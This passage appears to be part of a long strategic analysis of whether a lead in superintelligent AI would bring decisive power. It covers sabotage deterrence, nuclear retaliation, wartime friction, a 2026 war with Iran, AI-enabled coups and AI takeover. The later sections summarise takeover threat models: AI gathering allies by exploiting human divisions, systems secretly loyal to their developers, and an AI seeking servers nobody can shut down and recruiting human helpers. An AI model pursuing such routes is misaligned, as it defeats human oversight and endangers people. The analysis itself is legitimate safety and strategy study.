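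An alliance could restrain the leader by cutting off its supplies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan stopped supplying the leader, it would have to recreate decades of engineering. But both depend on American protection and would be far more likely to cut off China than the United States, so the supply chain could restrain China if it were ahead but would help the United States.

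### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals prevent any state from getting a decisive lead by threatening to disable its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think states are already close to it. A rival might secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see what is happening inside their data centres, and put those centres far from cities.

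Delay matters more in this contest than it did against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them and carried on. But if the leader in a race is four months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months puts it two months behind its rival. Everyone else then has a reason to sabotage the rival, which has become the new leader.

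A state considering an attack must also judge when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to justify one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch one another's progress than the scheme assumes. Satellites can see a data centre but not a better training method. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that spies would notice 80% of the time if it were close but raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it were not. Only about one alarm in four would be right. A state that bombed on every alarm would usually be starting a war over a false one, while a state that waited for certainty might wait too long.

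Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND express doubts about threats of sabotage in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes them as calling such threats "unilateral and coercive", and replies that the bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that threatening to disrupt it is self-defence. Both descriptions can be true, because each side in a race will probably see its own project as defensive. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it regarded the reactor as a threat, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

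The leader can also sabotage its rivals. If its AI is better at hacking, it can damage their projects more easily than they can damage its own, and so extend its lead. The two sides can therefore threaten each other most equally while they are still close, which is when the threat is least needed. Rivals far behind in hacking would have to rely on bombs, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres risks nuclear war.

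### Restraint and resilience

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to threats of preventive war that require less certainty about what a rival is doing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. But restraint is hard to verify, and a state that expected its rival to cheat would gain little from it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. They argue that avoiding disaster on the way to AGI would leave US leaders with more choices afterwards.

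A state that follows this advice doesn't have to guess when its rival will reach superintelligence, because most of the preparations are useful at any stage. They are also less likely to alarm the rival than a plan to bomb it. But the strategy works only if the defences can keep up. A state can survive two years of disadvantage if its opponent's weapons still have to get through its defences, but probably not if the opponent can disable those defences.

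### Nuclear retaliation

As Fearon argued, a weaker state can protect itself if it can still destroy some of an attacker's cities. To be safe, the attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead. Suppose the target has 100 warheads, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one before launch. If these chances are independent, about five warheads survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.6%. Even if missile defences stop 90% of the survivors, the attacker has about a 39% chance of losing at least one city. To cut that risk to about 10% with the same defences, the attacker would need a 99% chance of destroying each warhead before launch.

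These chances might not be independent. If the leader's AI broke into the network that carries launch orders, it could disable all 100 warheads with one attack. Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, so finding that boat could remove most of its ability to retaliate. AI should be good at picking out a submarine's faint signal from a mass of sensor data, although the oceans are enormous and sound behaves unpredictably in them.

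The leader would have trouble testing such a plan without revealing it, and a failure would be catastrophic. The target can also make the plan less likely to succeed by moving its missiles more often, allowing commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or launching as soon as its radar shows an attack. These measures make accidental war more likely, which gives the leader another reason not to frighten the target.

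Nuclear weapons protect much less well against other routes to dominance. No government could credibly threaten to destroy Washington because the American economy was growing too fast, or because American AI had taken over that government's domestic software industry. A leader that never invaded anyone and kept each step too small to fight over might gain control without giving its rivals a reason to launch. An AI acting for itself might also care less than a government about losing cities, although it would care about losing the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

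### Defending with weaker AI

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, has two endings. In the darker one, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this story while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that a world with the scenario's huge AI-driven advances in medicine would also be much better at detecting and stopping new diseases.

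His argument works best for defences that don't depend on outwitting the attacker. A good air filter removes new viruses as well as familiar ones, and ultraviolet light damages engineered germs as well as natural ones. The defenders' AI may be much weaker than the attacker's, as long as it can help them design and install such equipment. But they must install it in millions of buildings before the attack, and people are usually reluctant to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened.

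Software is hard to defend with a weaker AI. Suppose a country's systems contain 1,000 serious flaws and its own AI finds and repairs 95% of them. A stronger AI that can find all 1,000 still has 50 ways in. A better defending AI would leave fewer, and a finite program has a finite number of flaws, so the defender could eventually repair them all. In the meantime, it can limit the damage by disconnecting its most important systems from outside networks.

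Weaker AI therefore helps the target most when it is only slightly weaker than the leader's and the target has had time to use it. In four months, a country could repair a great deal of software but could not refit its buildings. It is unclear whether the leader would let its rivals have good AI at all, though the profits from selling it would pay for the leader's own research.

### Allies of the leader

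A leader can form coalitions too. Kokotajlo has argued that a small force can take over a much larger society without a huge technological advantage, citing Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He thinks AIs could do the same by exploiting divisions among people. He also expects an AI company would be more likely to gain control of a government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" than to fight one.

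Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He returned the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, most famously from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. The Tlaxcalans had also fought Cortés before deciding he was more useful as an ally. Pizarro arrived in Peru as a civil war between two brothers was ending, and in 1532 he and 168 men captured the winner.

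The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states combine against whoever threatens them most, which is not always whoever is strongest. Nearby enemies with aggressive intentions are usually more frightening than distant strangers. The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as the greater threat. A leader in AI could gain allies in the same way by offering protection to its neighbours' enemies, who might fear those neighbours more than a helpful foreign AI.

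Disease explains much of the Spanish success, because smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico during the war and probably reached Peru before Pizarro did. Albuquerque had no such help, and tropical diseases killed many of his own men. In 1511 he took Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with about 1,200 men and boats lent by Chinese merchants who resented the sultan. But many Muslim traders moved their business to other ports, and Portugal never got the control of the spice trade that it wanted. The Dutch and their local allies took the city in 1641.

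The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the conquests were much slower and less Spanish than the legend suggests. Local soldiers did most of the fighting. The Incas rose against Pizarro in 1536 and kept an independent state in the mountains until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. This counts against the idea that a few hundred men overpowered an empire in two or three years. But it supports Kokotajlo's main point, since a weak force can win if it persuades others to fight for it.

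Successful expeditions are also better remembered than failed ones. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four survived. Nobody has counted all such attempts, so we don't know how often a small force with better weapons succeeded. The conquistadors could draw on ships, horses and gunpowder from Spain, but an AI would have no distant homeland to send reinforcements. It would start in data centres that its opponents could reach.

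The Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about the Spaniards, while people have been discussing an AI takeover for decades. Potential allies can also learn from Tlaxcala, which helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs. Its people received privileges, including exemption from some taxes, but became subjects of the Spanish king like everyone else. If a superintelligence invited a government to help it against a neighbouring country, the government would have to ask what the superintelligence would need it for afterwards.

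## Friction: the gap between a plan and its execution

Cortés's retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520 went wrong partly because a portable bridge got stuck. The Aztecs had removed the bridges from the causeway leading out of the city, so his men carried a wooden one to lay across the gaps. After crossing the first gap they couldn't free it, and they had to cross the others under attack without it. The plan was reasonable, and a much cleverer commander might have chosen it too. A leader with superior AI would also have to carry out plans with equipment that can fail.

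### Where friction comes from

Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He imagined a traveller who expects an easy ride over the last two stages of his journey. At the next post station he finds no fresh horses. The country beyond is hilly, the road is bad, night falls, and he is glad to arrive at all. Each setback is small and simple, but together they ruin his timetable. An army is worse off, because any of its thousands of people may be late, lost or mistaken.

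Barry Watts, in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996), listed eight sources of friction in Clausewitz's thinking: danger, physical exertion, poor information, chance, resistance inside one's own forces, the enemy's unpredictable reactions, physical and political limits on the use of force, and a mismatch between means and ends. Robots would feel no danger and tire less than soldiers. AI would do less to reduce friction from the enemy's reactions, and it might not change a leader's own politics at all.

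If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only 36% of the time. Better planning that raised each step to 99% would bring that to 82%. A commander who keeps reserves and retries each failed step once can bring the original plan to 95%. So competent planners can already reduce friction a great deal, and an AI should do it better. But second attempts take time, and an enemy who sees the first one can prepare for the next.

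### The 1991 Gulf War

People who expect superintelligence to be decisive in war often cite the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and months to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Proponents argue that if a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can produce such a one-sided victory, an AI that produced decades of military progress could defeat anyone as easily.

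The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misplaced* (1996) that technology alone can't explain such a lopsided result. Some American marines fought in tanks of a type introduced around 1960, and they also lost very few tanks. The Iraqis made basic mistakes. Many crews piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles did not stop shells, and they showed American gunners where to aim. Units often posted no lookouts, so the Americans arrived without warning.

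Researchers had re-created one of the battles, 73 Easting, in a computer simulation. American losses rose sharply when the researchers changed the simulation so that the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, or so that the Americans lacked their newest equipment. Biddle concluded that Iraqi mistakes and American technology multiplied each other's effects. A sight that works through a sandstorm is useful against any enemy, but devastating against one that has no lookouts and hasn't dug in.

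A superior AI might supply skill as well as technology. It could spot every badly placed tank and perhaps trick the target into misplacing more. But the target can learn too. Weisiger points out that competent armies survive modern firepower by spreading out, hiding, and giving up ground to gain time. An AI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but he expects that those losses would still be heavy.

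There is little historical evidence on how well a good army would do against an enemy decades ahead in technology. Paul Scharre (2026), a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, cites another of Biddle's findings, that the average technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years. Wars like the 1991 Gulf War are rare, and Iraq, the weaker side, also fought badly.

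The political result was mixed. The coalition achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait. President Bush also publicly encouraged Iraqis to remove Saddam Hussein, but Saddam crushed the uprisings that followed and ruled for another twelve years. The coalition did not try to overthrow him, so its army did not fail at this. But its military superiority gave it much less influence over who governed in Baghdad than over who held Kuwait.

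### The promise to lift the fog of war

The victory encouraged American officers to expect even more from information technology. Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, thought linked sensors, computers and precise weapons would let a commander see nearly everything important on a battlefield 200 miles wide, in any weather. He called his book *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000). Some enthusiasts predicted that friction would shrink greatly or disappear.

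Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, gave three reasons why friction would persist. People have limited senses, memory and endurance, which evolution did not shape for modern war. The information a commander needs is scattered among many people and places, as Hayek said of economies, and nobody can gather it all in time. And combat is nonlinear, so a small event can have a very large effect.

Watts's first reason would be much weaker in a war fought by machines. AI would weaken the second but not remove it. The third would remain because it concerns the world, not the mind predicting it, though frequent corrections would help. Watts thought that victory depends on how much friction each side suffers relative to the other. An optimist can therefore agree that friction will never disappear and still expect the leader to win, if the target suffers far more of it.

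The Gulf War inspired Owens's prediction, but evidence from that war had already cast doubt on it. Air planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. Coalition aircraft flew over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but an official survey that Watts helped to write found no proof that they had destroyed any.

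Later wars produced similar surprises. After the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO said it had hit 93 Serbian tanks. American investigators on the ground reportedly found 14 wrecked tanks and many decoys, though the Serbs may have removed some wrecks. In March 2002 American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley, an area about ten kilometres across that they had watched closely. Biddle found that they had located fewer than half of the enemy positions before the troops arrived. Both opponents were weak, and Majalla's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* argues that American battle networks have looked faster and more effective than they are because the United States spent almost three decades fighting such opponents.

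New technology also brought new kinds of accident. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, a largely automated air-defence system, mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. This fits Gardner's (2024) argument in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that sensors, networks and autonomous machines reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may create more.

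Owens was right that armies would see much more. Scharre reports that drones now watch the front in Ukraine so constantly that neither side can easily gather forces for an attack. But Owens expected the United States to see while its enemies could not. In Ukraine both sides can see, and the result has been closer to deadlock than a quick victory.

### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six co-authors at RAND divided war into contests that recur in most campaigns and asked how AI might change each.

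| Contest | What the RAND team expects |
|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | Large numbers of cheap robots gain on small numbers of expensive weapons |
| Hiding against finding | Finding improves, but better deception can keep the contest open |
| Central against local command | A mixture of the two remains best |
| Cyber attack against cyber defence | Defence gains in the long run, though attackers still get in sometimes |

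The argument about quantity relies on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every fighter can shoot at every enemy, then

strength = quality × number²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a contest between 300 jets and 950 enemy drones, in which each jet is nine times as deadly as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The ninefold figure is the advantage that the Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter in service, had over the propeller-driven American Mustang. The RAND team thinks that is probably about as large as a quality advantage gets against a sophisticated opponent.

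Under the law, a leader with weapons 100 times as good can still lose to an enemy with more than ten times as many. Cheap robots also make large numbers easier to buy. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American Valkyrie would. If the J-20 were nine times as deadly, three times as many robots would match it for about 64% of the money.

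But the law assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone. If only the jets can find their targets, the drones' numbers help them much less. The tank losses of 1991 show how far a real battle can be from the model. A leader with robots that build robots might also have both better weapons and more of them. The law shows that a leader needs factories as well as ideas, but we can't use it to predict who will have more factories.

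Geist (one of Burdette's co-authors) and Blumenthal had already argued in *Military Deception* (2019) that technologies of misdirection were beating the promised ability to see the whole battlefield. They expected AI to create "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically. Such a system might move real launchers when no satellite is overhead, send out decoys, fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal something real to add to the confusion.

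Suppose the target has 50 missile launchers and 450 decoys, and the attacker has 100 missiles that never miss. If the attacker can't tell launchers from decoys, it will destroy about ten launchers. If its AI can rule out 80% of the decoys, 140 possible targets remain, and the attacker destroys about 36 launchers. If it can rule out 90%, 95 remain, and the attacker destroys every launcher. But if the target then doubles the number of decoys, 140 possible targets remain again, and about 14 launchers survive. The outcome depends on whether the target can make decoys faster than the attacker can learn to recognize them. If a decoy costs a hundredth as much as a missile, the target can afford to keep adding decoys for a long time.

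ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument on the same side. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The RAND team concludes from this that more computing power can't guarantee an answer in time. That is true, but the attacker rarely needs an exact answer, and good approximations often exist. A simpler and stronger argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have. If a decoy gives off the same heat, radar echo and radio signals as a launcher, the attacker can tell them apart only by knowing how each got there.

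The RAND team expects senior officers to keep setting goals while local units decide how to meet them. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and smarter machines at both levels do not remove this gap. An enemy that jams radio links widens it.

These are preliminary judgements about war against skilled opponents who adapt. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which reprints the main findings, warns against spending as if being first will give the United States an unassailable lead. A target with no good AI of its own would have much more trouble running deception on this scale.

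### Experiments, factories, supplies and sealed networks

Some delays have nothing to do with an enemy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Anthropic head Dario Amodei suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a project achieves if only the intelligence applied to it increases. Similarly, an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei listed things that limit the returns to intelligence, including missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions, the laws of physics and the speed of the outside world. For example, a cell culture takes time to grow, however clever the biologist is.

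The Manhattan Project employed some of the best physicists alive, but more than 80% of its money went to plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium for the atomic bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4%. Better physicists could perhaps have found a cheaper way to produce the material, but they could not have made a bomb without it.

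Suppose a new weapon takes eight years, with two for design, three for testing and three for building factories. If an AI finished the design in a day, the weapon would still take about six years. The AI could also look for ways around the other steps, as Amodei expected AI to do over time. If simulations replaced two-thirds of the testing, and the leader converted existing car factories in one year instead of building new ones, the weapon would take about two years. That is four times as fast, but far short of the 60-fold speed-up needed to open a 20-year gap in four months.

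Good theory can replace some experiments. The Los Alamos physicists were so sure of their simpler uranium design that they dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one, though they did test the more complicated plutonium design. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulations to check its arsenal, but it calibrates those simulations with data from more than a thousand earlier tests. An AI designing a new kind of weapon would have fewer earlier results to learn from.

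Supplies are another constraint, and engineers have often found ways around shortages, though with drawbacks. Germany lacked the nickel and chromium that jet engines need to withstand heat, so its engineers designed the Messerschmitt 262's engine to use very little of them. The engine worked but usually lasted only about 10 to 25 hours. Germany built some 1,400 of these jets but never had more than a few hundred in action, partly because it also ran short of fuel and trained pilots. Weisiger expects the same kind of pressure on an army run by AI. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target, so the leading side would have to replace its best machines constantly, and its advantage could last only as long as its supply of them.

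Networks with no outside connection are harder to break into than ordinary ones, but attackers have done it. Stuxnet reached such a network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on an infected USB stick that someone carried inside. This shows that the isolation can be breached, but not that AI could breach it reliably, which Weisiger thinks it could not. The attackers needed a person with access, and because they could not easily send the worm new instructions, they had to program everything it would do in advance. They reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. A superintelligence could write a better worm and choose the courier more carefully, but it would still have to get something physical into the building.

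The optimists' best answer is that the leader can choose its plan. An AI that expected new factories to take three years could choose a plan that needs none, such as hacking, bribery or buying existing weapons. Obstacles then matter only if every good plan runs into one. Plans that require action in many places, such as replacing a government or disarming a large army, probably do run into obstacles.

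### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States fought a war with Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026, using some of the world's leading AI. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons that attack together. Scharre adds in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* that commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets in mid-flight and used AI to keep up. The software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which now includes large language models. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of such models in battle.

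American forces made more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days and dominated the skies. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. One was an E-3 radar plane worth about $300 million, and its loss left the United States with only 15. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. He judged that the United States had not achieved its objectives. In July, the magazine's introduction to an interview with him, *The End of American Military Dominance?*, said that Iran appeared to have come out ahead.

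Supply was a large part of the trouble. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the Iranian Shahed drones it sometimes had to stop cost about $35,000 each, or perhaps as little as $7,000. The United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles and between 50% and 80% of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defence system, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years. Newer Merops interceptors cost about $15,000 each, so this imbalance looks fixable, but choosing targets faster could not have fixed it in March.

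In the Strait of Hormuz, a weaker side may need to achieve little. If a loaded tanker is worth $200 million and one voyage in 50 ends in its loss, the expected loss is $4 million a voyage, enough to keep many shipowners away. To cut that to $200,000, the stronger side would have to make 999 voyages in 1,000 safe. Iran has a long coast beside the strait and many cheap weapons, so even after thousands of successful strikes against them, it might still have enough to destroy more than one tanker in 1,000.

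The AI seems to have done the jobs people gave it, but none of those jobs was to open the strait or to get Iran's government to concede, and a better list of targets might not have achieved either. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed, because nobody has published a comparison with how the campaign would have gone without it. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a government also has a theory of victory, an account of how the AI will produce the outcome the government wants. A superintelligence might have supplied a better theory, or advised against the war. The war is weak evidence about systems that could invent weapons or run factories, because this AI helped people fight a familiar kind of air campaign.

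The US military's slow adoption of cheap drones is evidence of how slowly large organizations change. Such drones have been transforming the war in Ukraine for years, yet the US Army is buying 50,000 while Ukraine makes four million a year. A 2023 Pentagon programme to quickly field thousands of cheap autonomous machines produced only hundreds. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) calls the American gap in military AI institutional, not technological. Scharre compares this gap with Britain's loss of its early lead in aircraft carriers. Japan and the United States overtook Britain between the world wars, partly because Britain had put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aircraft.

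A clever adviser can point out such mistakes, but someone has to overrule the people who benefit from them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon took years to invest seriously in armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. Once the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them a priority in 2007, the Pentagon fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. Better advice might have brought his decision forward by several years, but building the vehicles would probably still have taken most of that year and a half.

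## How the answer depends on the aim and on who holds the advantage

An AI that is more than sufficient for one aim could be far from sufficient for another. Baldwin wrote that to judge whether an architect has enough materials, we should first find out whether the architect is planning a birdhouse or a cathedral. Similarly, American forces hit thousands of targets in Iran but did not open the Strait of Hormuz.

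### Seven aims

In this table, a target cooperates if it does something the leader wants and could have refused to do it.

| Aim | Does the leader need cooperation? | What could still stop the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Deter an attack | A little, since the target has to hold back | A rival that attacks early out of fear |
| Win a battle | No | Enemy numbers, deception, accidents, shortages |
| Disarm a rival by force | No | Hidden weapons, retaliation |
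| Extract a concession | Yes, from a government | Resolve, doubts about the leader's strength, fear of the next demand |
| Govern a foreign population | Yes, from many people for years | Lack of legitimacy, silent witnesses, too few guards |
| Take over one's own state | Yes, from soldiers and officials, until machines replace them | Refusals, rival forces, AI that follows the law |
| Defeat humanity outright | Only from a few people, early on | Shutdown, dependence on human industry, the number of opponents |

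Superior AI helps most directly where the leader needs no cooperation and can, in Schelling's terms, take what it wants. An attacker can destroy a tank without its crew's cooperation, but a farmer can refuse to inform on his neighbours. The paradox of unrealized power should therefore be strongest where the leader needs cooperation, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

The answer also depends on how many people must cooperate and for how long. A concession may need one signature on one day, while governing a country takes the cooperation of millions for decades.

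Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right, the leading country would win every battle, but the comparison doesn't show whether it could govern the other country afterwards.

Success at one aim can also make another harder to achieve. Baldwin noted that weapons suited to a first strike may make their owner less able to deter attacks. If the leader's AI could soon destroy a rival's missiles, the rival would have a reason to use them while it still had them.

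### Disarming a nuclear rival

Disarming a rival may be the hardest military aim in the table, even though the rival doesn't have to agree to it. The United States is about 15 times as rich as Russia, but *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, explains that the United States can't simply impose its will because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

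According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to track mobile launchers for long enough to hit them, and score almost direct hits on missile silos. Good missile defences would let it miss a few. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that it would also have to find every submarine at the same time. The defender could use decoys and tunnels, move its launchers at night and attack the satellites that look for them.

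Suppose a rival has five missile submarines at sea, and the leader can track each of them 90% of the time. If the gaps in tracking are independent, the leader is tracking all five 59% of the time, and it could wait for such a moment. But it would also have to be sure that all five tracks were really submarines. If each has a 2% chance of being a decoy or a mistake, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

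Cooperation therefore explains only part of the difficulty. An aim is also hard to achieve when partial success is nearly useless. An army that wins 95% of its battles will probably win the war, but a country that destroys 95% of an enemy's large nuclear arsenal may still lose several cities.

Better AI would affect these two difficulties differently. Finding a submarine is a technical problem, so a state with a long enough lead in AI might solve it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence, partly because a state can keep its launch systems off outside networks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily, because a state without comparable AI can't improve its defences fast enough. Both could be right, since Delaney is discussing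 an early superintelligence and the other paper the long run. It is much less clear that any amount of technical progress would make a population accept a ruler it hated.

Even a successful disarming strike would not complete the conquest. According to the capabilities-gap article, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, the leader would still need the disarmed state to surrender. Most governments probably would, but the leader would then have to govern the country or find someone who could.

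### Democracies and their scruples

Some leaders will not do everything they can. Delaney expects an American government to be wary of risking a major war for a decisive advantage, because its voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. He estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down if China attacked its AI projects. He also notes that hawks might win the argument by making compromise look weak.

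Other restraints include voters' dislike of casualties and the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which AI Frontiers lists among the obstacles to a disarming strike. But many of these restraints concern the harm a war would do, which superior AI might reduce. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that more precise missiles could make a strike with few deaths politically feasible. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, imagines a state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch without killing anyone. A democracy that would never destroy twenty cities might well use such a switch.

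The leader might also decide that dominating others wasn't worth the trouble. Delaney points out that by confronting China, the leader could divert resources from its rapid growth and lose the gains from trade. Still, a rival would be unwise to rely on this restraint.

### Firms and the states that protect them

A firm that builds the best AI needs a state to enforce its contracts and let it keep its data centres. Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

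That team was small by today's standards. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, so a firm spending $50 billion a year would need to spend only 54 times as much to match them. Another reader objected that a firm wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal, or undermine the institutions meant to stop it, as the Italian mafia has done.

Amodei, who runs an AI firm, worries that companies could become powerful enough to capture governments, and cites the East India Company as an example. By the early nineteenth century this British trading company ruled much of India and had more soldiers than the British army. But it had needed a government loan in the 1770s to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament tightened its control of the company in 1773 and 1784. Most of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over the company's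 territories the next year. So a firm can conquer a great deal and still depend on its home government and its own soldiers, though AI might end its dependence on soldiers sooner than its dependence on government.

### Taking over one's own state

A group that seized control of its own government would have a tax office, a police force and courts whose staff already knew the country. A foreign conqueror usually arrives with an army designed to fight other armies. In Baldwin's terms, the group's resources would suit the scope and domain of its aim much better than the conqueror's.

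Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than top human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough when other units did not intervene, but the plotters still needed obedient soldiers. The report says AI could remove this need if officials replaced people with AI systems that obeyed only those officials, if developers secretly made widely used systems loyal to themselves, or if a few people kept the most capable AI for their own use.

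A group that seized power would not automatically inherit the old government's legitimacy, and Forethought calls such a coup "wholly illegitimate". But some leaders have authority beforehand. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders, and could do so long before anyone suspected him of planning a coup. He could then remove the checks on his power one at a time, while lawyers argued over whether each step was legal. Many citizens would probably keep paying their taxes out of habit. And if AI had replaced the officials, he might not face the refusals that defeated Kapp.

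A ruler might also need less from the public. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable than those that depend on taxpayers, and Forethought suggests that taxing AI companies could have a similar effect.

Forethought's remedies would restore some of the missing refusals. They include training AI to follow the law, buying military systems from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. A determined president could remove some of these safeguards. But Forethought expects that many potential coup leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder could prevent most attempts.

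The report adds that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control the rest of the world. This is a much larger claim, because other countries' police and tax offices would not already be working for the new ruler, who would face the same difficulties as any foreign power.

### An AI that wants nothing from people

An AI acting for itself might not care whether anyone accepted its rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would probably have goals unrelated to human welfare, and would kill everyone while pursuing them. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes Bostrom's similar suggestion that an AI ready to act openly might first kill people to remove opposition.

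Most of the evidence about stubborn populations would be irrelevant to an AI that aimed to kill people. Power in Baldwin's sense means getting someone to do something, and a killer may need nothing from the victim. Karnofsky's definition of defeat also covers enslavement and forcible containment. The evidence would matter more for those aims, because an owner must threaten and supervise slaves to make them work, and someone has to guard prisoners.

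Even an AI that wanted everyone dead would probably need some people's help first. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects AIs to look for property and servers that nobody can shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting these for them, or sincerely promise to treat their helpers well after taking over. A few accomplices could be enough, and the AIs could choose them from billions of people, so this would be much easier than winning over a country.

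Industry would be a bigger constraint. An AI that killed everyone before robots could run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. Until robots could do that work, people could stop the AI by refusing to work, but only if they knew what it was planning. Karnofsky thinks the scale of the threat could remain ambiguous for a long time, since humans would officially own the property.

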